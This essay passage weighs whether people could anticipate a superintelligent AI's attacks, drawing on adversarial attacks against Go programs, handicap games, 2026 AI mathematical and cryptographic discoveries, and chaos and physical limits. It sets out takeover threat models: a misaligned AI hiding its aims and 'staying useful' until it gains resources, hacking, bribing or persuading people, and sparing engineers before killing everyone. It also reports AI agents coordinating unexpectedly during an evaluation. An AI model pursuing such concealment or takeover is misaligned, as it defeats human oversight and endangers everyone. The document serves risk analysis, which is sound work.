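A commenter on Wentworth's essay distinguished reviewers who know they are unsure from those who feel sure but have overlooked something. The first group can ask for an explanation or reject the plan. If an AI needs permission to act, refusing whatever nobody can explain gives some protection even under strong uncontainability. For example, the 11th-century householder can refuse to install a machine he doesn't understand, though his house will stay hot. Defenders can't refuse in this way when an attacker acts without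 asking permission.

Refusal also fails when something dangerous looks harmless. An 11th-century gatekeeper who searches visitors for swords and poison would accept a brooch of radioactive cobalt as a gift for his lord. He could examine it for a week without finding anything wrong, and when the household fell ill, nobody would suspect the brooch. A rule against all gifts from strangers would have kept the brooch out without anyone knowing what it was, but a visitor could still bring the cobalt in as a horseshoe.

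## What superhuman play in Go and chess shows

Writers on AI often cite the board game Go for an example of a program doing something no person expected. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones never move, but a player who fills the last empty point next to a group of enemy stones captures the group. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Lee lost 4–1, though according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* he had predicted that he would win in a landslide.

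### Move 37

In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Players had long avoided pressing on a stone from the fifth line because the opponent can respond by taking solid territory along the edge. Envisioning's glossary entry *move 37* reports that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the year before, said that it "goes against all conventional teaching". In the same statement, which the Barbican Centre reproduces, he said AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it.

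With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty, so someone choosing among them at random would have had about a 1 in 325 chance of picking this move. The estimated chance that a human player would pick it was about thirty times lower. A forecaster who knew human Go well would therefore have given the move a lower probability than one who knew nothing about the game.

The estimate came from AlphaGo's policy network, which DeepMind first trained on thousands of expert games. This network proposed moves, and AlphaGo then searched ahead from them and estimated who would win. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* explains that the move needed a very high estimated value to overcome its low probability. The move gave up points at the edge for influence over the centre, and the search found this to be a good exchange in this position.

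Move 37 did not settle the game, though. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the game with KataGo, a newer program. The largest single jump in AlphaGo's favour came at move 50. Lee, as White, played the even-numbered moves, so the most likely cause is a mistake by him.

### Move 78

Two games later, Lee played move 78 between two black stones in the middle of the board, and AlphaGo replied badly and lost. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that AlphaGo had not anticipated the move, which commentators called brilliant. AlphaGo had again estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in ten thousand. It mostly searched likely moves, so it had probably done little work on how to answer this one.

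AlphaGo had been ahead until Lee's move 78. Aja Huang, one of its developers, said a few months later that an improved version would answer the move correctly and keep the lead. If so, the move worked only because AlphaGo was unprepared for it, and a better-prepared opponent of the same general strength would have survived.

### Complete lists and bad rankings

Before move 37, any spectator could have listed every empty point on the board, including the one AlphaGo chose. AlphaGo's list of Lee's legal moves also included move 78. In both cases the surprise was how good the move was. The match is therefore good evidence that prediction fails, which is step 1 of the argument, but little evidence that listing fails, which is step 2.

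Nobody had listed the plan behind AlphaGo's move 37, but Go is a closed game, so even this omission is weak evidence about how many options people overlook in the physical world.

The match does show that a defender can have a complete list of possible attacks and still be unprotected. A town with 325 gates can't guard them all, so it has to choose. If it gives the gate the attacker will use a thirtieth of the average priority, it will probably leave that gate unguarded. Step 4's conclusion, that the defences leave a winning attack open, could then be true even if step 2 were false.

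Chess endgames provide an extreme example of complete lists that people do not understand. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves, and grandmasters cannot say what many of those moves are for, although anyone can see the checkmate at the end. Programs found these wins by working backwards through all the positions. This method works only when there are few enough positions to go through, so nobody could use it to plan an attack on a country.

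### How much people have learned from the programs

Professionals could learn to expect moves like AlphaGo's. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, the Go program KataGo selected the move it rated best and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the human one. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if the chance of winning is 60 per cent after KataGo's move and 57 per cent after the human one, the human move scores 97. Average quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs.

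The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. Before AlphaGo, these new moves scored about 0.6 points lower than familiar ones. Afterwards the difference was about 0.1, because familiar moves had improved by 0.6 points and new ones by 1.1. Players also left known sequences earlier than before. The gains per move are small, but each player makes 30 of the 60 opening moves the study covers.

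Memorising the programs' moves cannot explain the whole improvement in human play. Quality rose even among the roughly 60 per cent of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, though 99 per cent of games have diverged from all earlier games by move 21. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, but the timing of the improvement makes another cause unlikely.

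Cerioli and colleagues studied style rather than quality in professional Go games from 1980 to 2026. They measured "strategic tension", or how strongly the fate of each group of stones and each disputed area depends on the others. When tension is high, one move can affect several fights at once. Tension rose over the period, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high since, which brings human play closer to that of the engines.

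But the rise began around 2008, when programs were still weaker than professionals, so learning from superhuman play can explain only part of it. Professionals have learned to enter the complicated positions of the new style, but they seem to play them less well than the programs do. In balanced positions, professionals' error rate climbs steadily through the late middlegame, while that of the engines in the study stays low.

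Schut and colleagues tested the same kind of learning more directly by having grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions. They first searched inside AlphaZero for patterns of activity that separated the line of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it taught an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose better moves, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. The teaching test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the comparison with human games removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. The grandmasters then studied 13 of the remaining concepts. They improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

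In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only lasting difference was that Black's pawn had advanced one square. Several moves later, this let White give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and still have the better game. The same sacrifice would have lost with the pawn on its original square.

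Every step of this plan is easy to follow once someone shows it, so it is a clear example of weak uncontainability applied to plans. But Schut and colleagues chose the concepts because they were teachable, so their results show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, not that they can learn most of them. Many of the rejected patterns may just have been familiar or useful in only one position.

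Studies of the inner workings of chess programs also point to a partial overlap with human thinking. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in the program, although it had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers that make it play better.

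### The weak program that beats KataGo

Lee was one of the best players in history when he won, but a much weaker player can also beat a superhuman program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that loses to amateurs but won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo. KataGo was searching about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour even on a powerful home computer, the weak program still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

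The attacking program lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. An amateur would see the danger much earlier.

People can copy the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the program's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Others have since used the trick against several other strong programs.

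These results are an exception to the rule that a stronger player's win is easy to predict. Amateurs beat the attacking program, KataGo beats amateurs, and the attacking program beats KataGo, so no set of ratings fits all three results. Ratings predict well when both players are trying to play good Go, but not when one has trained only to exploit the other's mistakes.

A less capable side can therefore find an option that a more capable one has overlooked, but Wang's team had advantages that defenders might lack. Their program trained for the equivalent of about six years on a single graphics processor, against copies of KataGo that did not learn from losing. It could also test how KataGo's network would respond to any position. People had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the team knew, no one had exploited this weakness. Defenders who held a copy of a dangerous AI might find its weaknesses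 in the same way, but an attacker could also do this with a copy of the defenders' AI.

Repairing the weakness has proved hard. KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the improved versions soon learned to beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against several defended programs:

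| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. KataGo's training didn't include this attack because nobody knew of it. The other attacks were all variations on the ring, which the developers knew about. A person can explain to a novice how to defend against every version, but KataGo learned to handle the examples it had seen without learning the general idea.

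The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds of training, one new attacker won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining two designs greatly reduced the success rate of one ring attack, which had averaged about 70 per cent. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes few resources, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely.

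One defence did stop an attack completely. Before they found the ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained a program that tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. They then added a rule that let KataGo pass only when this could not change the result. The attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. The rule blocked every version of the trick, including any that nobody had thought of, but it did not stop the ring attack.

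These experiments support step 3 of the argument, that people build defences against the attacks they have listed, and show how such defences can fail even in a closed game. In Go, the attackers could try again after every loss, but a misaligned AI that revealed itself in a failed attack might not get another chance.

### How much a head start is worth

A weaker player can also win by starting with an advantage. Both Go and chess have traditional handicaps, which let players measure how large a gap in skill a given advantage makes up for.

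Even a small advantage matters between equal players. In many Go tournaments, White receives 7.5 points as compensation for moving second. By KataGo's estimate, this is slightly too much and leaves Black with about a 40 per cent chance of winning at the start. Under the Elo formula, that equals a lead of about 70 rating points for White. A very large advantage can cancel any difference in skill. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional who began with nine extra stones on the board would beat any opponent, human or AI, virtually every time. Pelrine gave a KataGo bot those nine stones and still beat it with the ring attack, so knowing the right weakness outweighed a handicap that would normally decide the game.

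In chess, the stronger player gives odds by removing one of its own pieces before the first move. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the engine Komodo, which started each game without a knight, and won 5–1. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a 280-point lead for Smerdon. If Komodo would normally have led him by about 800 points, the knight was worth roughly 1,100 points. Six games are too few for a precise figure, and engine and human ratings do not use quite the same scale, but the missing knight clearly outweighed a very large lead in skill.

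Later results have been better for the engines. Developers have trained versions of the engine Leela for games that it starts with missing pieces, and these versions have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. An ordinary engine chooses its moves as if its opponent will play nearly as well as it does, so it rates such a position as losing and does not favor the moves most likely to confuse a person. The special versions learn to avoid exchanges and keep the game complicated. How much of a skill gap a missing knight offsets therefore depends on how well the stronger side knows its opponent's weaknesses, and on how much time the weaker side has to think.

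In a conflict with a misaligned AI, humanity would start with far more resources. People own the factories, power stations and weapons, as well as the computers the AI runs on. An AI with no money, no robots and one guarded data centre might be like a chess player who starts without a queen or rooks, and it might lose even if it were far more skilled.

This comparison probably makes the defenders' position look better than it is. A chess player who is a queen ahead controls all his pieces, whereas an AI could hack, bribe or persuade parts of the human side to work for it. It could also gain resources before any conflict, by earning money or because companies and armies chose to give it control of their equipment. In odds chess, both players know the game has begun and can see the whole board. An AI that expected to lose an open conflict would have good reason to stay useful until it had more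 resources, and in the meantime people might not realise they had an opponent.

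## Unexpected results produced by AI systems in 2026

Mathematics and computer science are a better test than Go of whether experts overlook whole options, because nobody can list the ideas that might prove a theorem the way they can list the legal moves in Go. In October and November 2026, AI systems built by OpenAI and Anthropic produced results in these fields that surprised many leading experts.

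### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Xu (2026), in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, describes it using switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Engineers can translate many practical problems, such as scheduling and chip design, into this form.

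Ten switches have about a thousand possible settings, and a few hundred switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers found ways to avoid trying every setting, but the time still grew exponentially with the number of switches, n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method could avoid this exponential growth. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some number c greater than zero. If c were 0.01, a hundred extra switches would double the minimum time.

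On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a method that breaks this limit. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the number of steps, apart from smaller factors, as

2^(K · n · log log n / √(log n))

where K is a constant. As n grows, the number multiplying it in the exponent shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any c that a defender of the hypothesis might choose. It shrinks very slowly. If K is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the multiplier is about 0.66 for 2^100 switches and 0.13 for 2^10,000.

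Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of OpenAI's two versions of the method tries every setting when a puzzle has fewer than 2^131,071 switches and rules. No computer could store a puzzle that large, so the method is useless in practice.

Anthropic published its own refutation the next day. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October without human input. Two companies' models had found, within weeks of each other, something that specialists had missed for 27 years. This suggests that any sufficiently strong searcher could have found the idea and that its discovery did not depend on one system's luck.

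Most specialists had expected the hypothesis to survive. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, published a note from about two years earlier that called it "widely believed". One reason he gave was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed, though he added that this was not mathematical evidence.

The same note endorsed two similar assumptions, and Anthropic refuted both. One concerns finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers believed that no method could do much better than n^2 steps for a list of n numbers, but the new method takes about n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, and the method's overheads probably outweigh the saving.

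Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard. For instance, if it had been true, finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another would have taken exponential time. These conclusions have lost their support, but Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

People understood the refutation fairly quickly, as weak uncontainability predicts. Impagliazzo told Xu's newspaper that the first version he received from OpenAI was completely unreadable, so he and other experts rewrote it before publication. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described an even simpler one.

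### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI had released a much larger collection of results on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's conjecture is about puzzles in which each rule links two items, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. According to the conjecture, even when some assignment of values satisfies 99 per cent of the rules, finding one that satisfies just 1 per cent can be extremely hard if there are enough possible values. It follows that for many practical problems, no fast method can give even slightly better approximate answers than a standard one, unless a large class of famously hard problems turns out to be easy.

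This time the AI proved what some experts already believed, but its method was surprising. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, sent her first impressions to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who reprints them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a redundant way of writing information so that a few spot checks can reveal errors. The code was neither of the ones she named as familiar, and she called it "alien craziness". She still suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

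Moshkovitz also complained that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. She asked one of OpenAI's models what a central part of the proof achieved, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered through the text. Gasarch reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that Fortnow got a better-written version from Claude. Defenders might similarly ask an AI to explain a suspicious plan, but they would often have to take part of the explanation on trust because they couldn't check it line by line as mathematicians can.

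The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. The Unique Games proof is therefore weaker evidence that experts can quickly understand what an AI finds than the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is. But experts were also making progress on the problem themselves. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof.

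### Familiar questions and unexpected answers

People had asked all these questions long before the AI systems answered them. Anyone who calls a statement a hypothesis accepts that it could be false. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of the Unique Games Conjecture or of a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though he thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon. Experts had anticipated the possible outcomes but not the methods, and they were badly wrong about the dates. In January 2026, for example, Gasarch expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in 10 to 20 years.

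In 2022, Fortnow also thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. He writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he "failed to imagine" that AI would find the proofs itself in less than five years, and that he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

A defender could have prepared for a hypothesis to fail without knowing how it would fail. Defenders would find it harder to prepare for the failure of an assumption they never noticed making. The October results provide little evidence about that case because people chose the problems.

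The results also make the AI seem to succeed more often than it does. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow counts 372 solved problems in OpenAI's release of 6 October but notes that these were under 10 per cent of the problems the AI had tried. If so, it failed on more than 3,300. A success rate that low would still be useful to an attacker who could test ideas in private, as a mathematician can, but much less so if every failed attempt risked alerting the defenders.

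### Lattice cryptography

In cryptography, a surprising answer can directly weaken a defence. Much of today's encryption would fail against a large quantum computer, so governments and companies are replacing it. The leading replacements rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some grid problems, such as finding the point nearest a given position, seem hard even for quantum computers.

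Some cryptographic systems use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the systems more efficient but may also give attackers something to exploit. Examples include ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both are standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results about lattices that an internal Claude model had found. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. A panel of cryptographers assessed the work in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

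The panel concluded that the new algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Against either standard, it would need vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

The algorithm has changed how much security designers would gain from making the structured parts of a lattice larger. The panel expects researchers to improve it soon, but does not know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. The panel also mentions separate work that used the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to find slightly better theoretical attacks, using ordinary computers, on structured lattices. The refutation had led to this second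 unexpected result in about a month, in a field with real users.

Some of Anthropic's findings favored defenders. Its model found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthened the theory behind them. The panel counted this as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. One model's failure to find an attack doesn't rule out success by a stronger model, but it raises the standard an attacker would have to meet.

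The panel recommends steps that defenders can take without knowing what the next attack will be: continuing to replace the old encryption, using the highest security level each application can support, combining systems based on different mathematics, and designing software so that engineers can quickly swap out a system that fails.

A more serious discovery became public the same week, on 2 December, when US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography already in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement with OpenAI three days later, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed. They do not affect NIST's new standards, which rely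 on different mathematics, and are unrelated to the lattice results.

Both companies now plan to replace their own vulnerable encryption by the middle of 2027, after first expecting to take several years. Of these discoveries, the undisclosed weaknesses come closest to what step 4 of the argument describes, a useful attack that defenders had not listed. Experts had not anticipated the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis either, but it was harmless, while the weaknesses were important enough to change the plans of governments and companies. Researchers evidently recognised the weaknesses once the models had found them, which again fits weak uncontainability, but outsiders cannot judge how hard they were to understand.

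### Proofs are easier to check than attacks

The October proofs fit weak uncontainability better than strong, as any complete proof would. Such a proof starts from assumptions its readers share and includes every step that follows, so a patient reader has all the facts needed to check it. Proofs therefore cannot provide an example of strong uncontainability, even if AI systems are capable of it in other areas.

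Mathematicians can also hand most of the checking to a computer. OpenAI and Anthropic translated their refutations into Lean, a language in which a program verifies each step. Gasarch warns that if somebody mistranslates the theorem, the program may verify a different statement from the one intended. Szeider therefore compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the intended result and found the statement correct, though for a slightly slower version of the method. He had to read only the statement, because the program had checked the proof.

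No program can do this for an attack on a power grid or a plan to manipulate a minister, because success depends on how particular machines and people behave. Attackers also have no reason to explain their plans. Even OpenAI, which was trying to help its readers, described its manuscripts in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* as "a form of raw research data" that outside experts would have to turn into understanding.

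People can also verify a proof without understanding it when no AI is involved. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student in 1985 verifying every step of a difficult proof. When his supervisor asked for the idea behind it, he "had nothing". A defender who has verified an attack in this way knows that it is dangerous and can block that exact version, but probably needs to understand the idea behind it to block variations.

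### Attacks seen so far

Attacks on real systems in the autumn of 2026 were much less inventive than the mathematical results. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the centre found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

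This is evidence against expecting AI help to produce a stream of unimagined attacks straight away, so defending against the listed attacks is still well worth the effort. It is weaker evidence about a misaligned superintelligence. The attackers used cheap or illicitly resold models, not the unreleased systems that found the weaknesses in cryptography. They also had little reason to invent anything while familiar methods worked, and the centre could assess only the attacks that somebody had noticed.

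METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had coordinated during a July cybersecurity evaluation in ways their evaluators had not planned for. The general possibility was not new. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named AI agents conspiring to hack websites as a sign that it was time to panic.

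## What physics, chaos and hidden information rule out

Some critics accept that nobody could list all of a superintelligence's options, but doubt that the unlisted ones include a winning attack, because the world limits what any attacker can do. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist Dan Roberts objects that extreme AI scenarios focus on what is logically possible instead of what is physically possible. The objection is fair, but how much it helps a defender depends on the limit, and some limits rule out much less than they seem to.

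### Physical law

Conservation of energy is as firm a limit as any. No machine gives out more energy than it takes in, so an attacker needs fuel, sunlight or a power line. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superintelligence very likely won't overturn the known laws of physics, so its inventions may look familiar to us. The 11th-century householder did not know the laws behind an air conditioner, but modern engineers know most of the laws that matter for a machine of ordinary size.

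Nothing travels faster than light, which takes about 0.07 seconds to cover half the Earth's circumference. This delay matters more to a fast mind than to a slow one. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most a hundred times a second. Even if imitating each firing took a thousand switches in a row, a digital mind could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. Two copies of such a mind on opposite sides of the world could each do 11 minutes of human thinking while waiting for a message from the other, although the delay is shorter than a human blink.

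Computing also requires a minimum amount of energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, includes this among the limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. But the limit is very high. A data centre with 100 megawatts of power could erase about 3.5 × 10^28 bits a second before reaching it. Raye agrees there is plenty of room below such limits, and thinks better use of the computers already on Earth could produce "absurd amounts of knowledge".

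A particle accelerator can turn lead into gold, which chemistry can't do. When two lead nuclei narrowly miss each other in the Large Hadron Collider, their electromagnetic fields sometimes knock three protons out of one of them, leaving a gold nucleus. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* reports that this produced about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018. Together they weighed 29 picograms, and they broke up almost at once. This way around the chemical limit is far too expensive to affect the price of gold.

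### Pinball and the growth of errors

Chaos limits prediction even for someone who knows all the relevant laws. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, analyzed a simplified game of pinball as an example. A ball moves without friction among three round disks, each with radius R = 2 cm and separated from each other by a gap L = 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible.

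Suppose that two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles. If they hit it almost head-on, the angles differ by d/R, and the bounce doubles the difference. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

2L × d/R = 5d

The uncertainty about a pinball's position grows at least fivefold each time it bounces off a disk, and more if the hit is glancing. If the uncertainty starts at 10^-10 m, about the width of an atom, after 12 bounces it is 5^12 × 10^-10 m, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball expected to hit the centre of the next disk might miss it completely. Starting with a smaller error would not help, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. Heninger concludes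 that no intelligence could predict the game beyond 12 bounces.

Better equipment extends the forecast very slowly. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can foresee about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the size of an atom, adds only about nine more.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses pinball as an example of a task at which even a superintelligence would have little advantage, because no one, however intelligent, can predict a long series of bounces. A superintelligence could be far better than any human at chess, but at tic-tac-toe it couldn't beat people who already play perfectly. The page also describes as ridiculous the kind of story in which an AI makes a remark that changes somebody's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a chain of events that no human could follow and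 that ends with someone building the AI's factories.

Chaos may also make people harder to manipulate. Networks of neurons can amplify small differences in less than a second, so even a very accurate copy of a minister's brain might soon behave differently from the minister. If so, an attacker could not test ten thousand sentences on the copy and pick one that was certain to work. But human swindlers succeed without such copies. AI Impacts suggests comparing the claim with the most effective brainwashing people have managed, but has not yet done so.

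For most real systems, nobody can derive the limit from a few lines of geometry. Meteorologists have long thought that growing errors make it impossible to forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim tested this with the weather model GraphCast in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the initial weather data given to the model until its forecast matched what later happened as closely as possible. The average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

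The experiment shows that such starting points exist, but not that anyone could find them in time, because a real forecaster doesn't know the later weather. The same starting points reduced a second model's error by at most 21 per cent, so some of the adjustment was compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Even so, the two-week limit that a defender might rely on is an estimate, and it looks less secure than it did.

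### Steering and averages

Good pinball players rarely need to predict 12 bounces. Heninger observes that they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a high-scoring ramp, and keep it away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. He takes this as a sign that chaos limits skill. Several commenters on *You can't predict a game of pinball* see it as a refutation of his argument, and one repeats a claim that professionals can go for days without losing a ball, until they tire.

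The longest of these replies distinguishes predicting a process from controlling it. A machine that could nudge Heninger's ball after every bounce could keep it going for as long as the machine had power, without ever predicting more than one bounce ahead. If each nudge left an error of 0.1 mm, the error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next disk, or a little more after a glancing hit, and the next nudge would correct it. Experimental fusion reactors similarly use fast control systems that aren't especially clever to hold a very hot, unstable gas in place.

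Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, tried this kind of control on a simulated cyclone. Every hour for 72 hours, their program took imperfect measurements of the storm, forecast the next hour, and chose where to remove water vapour just above the sea. The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment. Sawada and colleagues estimate that choosing the location in this way could keep each intervention under 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the ocean.

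The cyclone was simulated, and the program planned its interventions with the same weather model that generated the storm. Removing that much vapour would also require cutting evaporation from the sea by a quarter to a half, and a surface film has come close to that only under idealised conditions. Nobody can yet weaken a real cyclone this way, but the experiment illustrates how a one-hour forecast can be enough to influence a chaotic system for three days.

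An attacker that steers this way has to keep measuring and intervening. If it loses its connection for a day, the errors start to grow again. Each intervention also gives someone another chance to notice. Chaos therefore makes a subtle plan much harder to start and leave alone than to keep adjusting.

Other plans work whatever the details turn out to be. A casino does not know where the roulette ball will land, but on a wheel with 37 pockets, one of them a zero, it makes an average profit of 1/37 of the stake on a bet on red. On 100,000 bets of €10, it can expect about €27,000, give or take €3,200. *The Structure of Opacity* makes the general point that one simplified description of a system may predict its average behaviour, and another may allow someone to control it, even if none can predict its exact future. For example, someone who wants to ruin a currency with forged banknotes doesn't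 need to know who will spend them.

### Rivers on a dry planet

Ball bases a related argument on computational irreducibility, an idea he takes from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* explains that the only way to predict a future state of an irreducible system is to simulate everything that leads up to it. Ball imagines a dry, mountainous planet where rain will soon fall. Someone shows a superintelligence a map of the planet and asks exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in 50 years. Ball thinks no computation could produce the answer before the 50 years were up.

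Irreducibility alone would not make anyone wait 50 years. It prevents a computer from skipping steps, but a fast computer can still run through them faster than nature does, as weather models do every day. An exact answer is difficult because it depends on pebbles and showers that are on no map, and a simulation without them would gradually go wrong.

Ball deliberately does not ask roughly where the water will collect. A geographer could answer much of that question from the map, because water runs downhill. Someone who needed a river in a particular valley could dig a channel.

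### Knowledge that thinking cannot supply

Ball also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that an economy depends on knowledge scattered among many people, which no central planner could gather. Ball's modern example is the chipmaker TSMC. It has skills that its staff hold only collectively and secrets that Taiwanese law forbids anyone to publish, and an AI could not work out either from first principles.

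A skill is harder to steal than a secret. A thief can copy a secret formula in a second, but a rival that hired half of TSMC's engineers might still make bad chips for years. An attacker that wants chips may not need the skill, though, because it can buy them as TSMC's customers do. The skill is a serious obstacle mainly for an attacker that has to replace the people who have it. An AI that killed everyone would have to make its own spare parts, so it would have good reason to keep the engineers alive until its machines could do their work.

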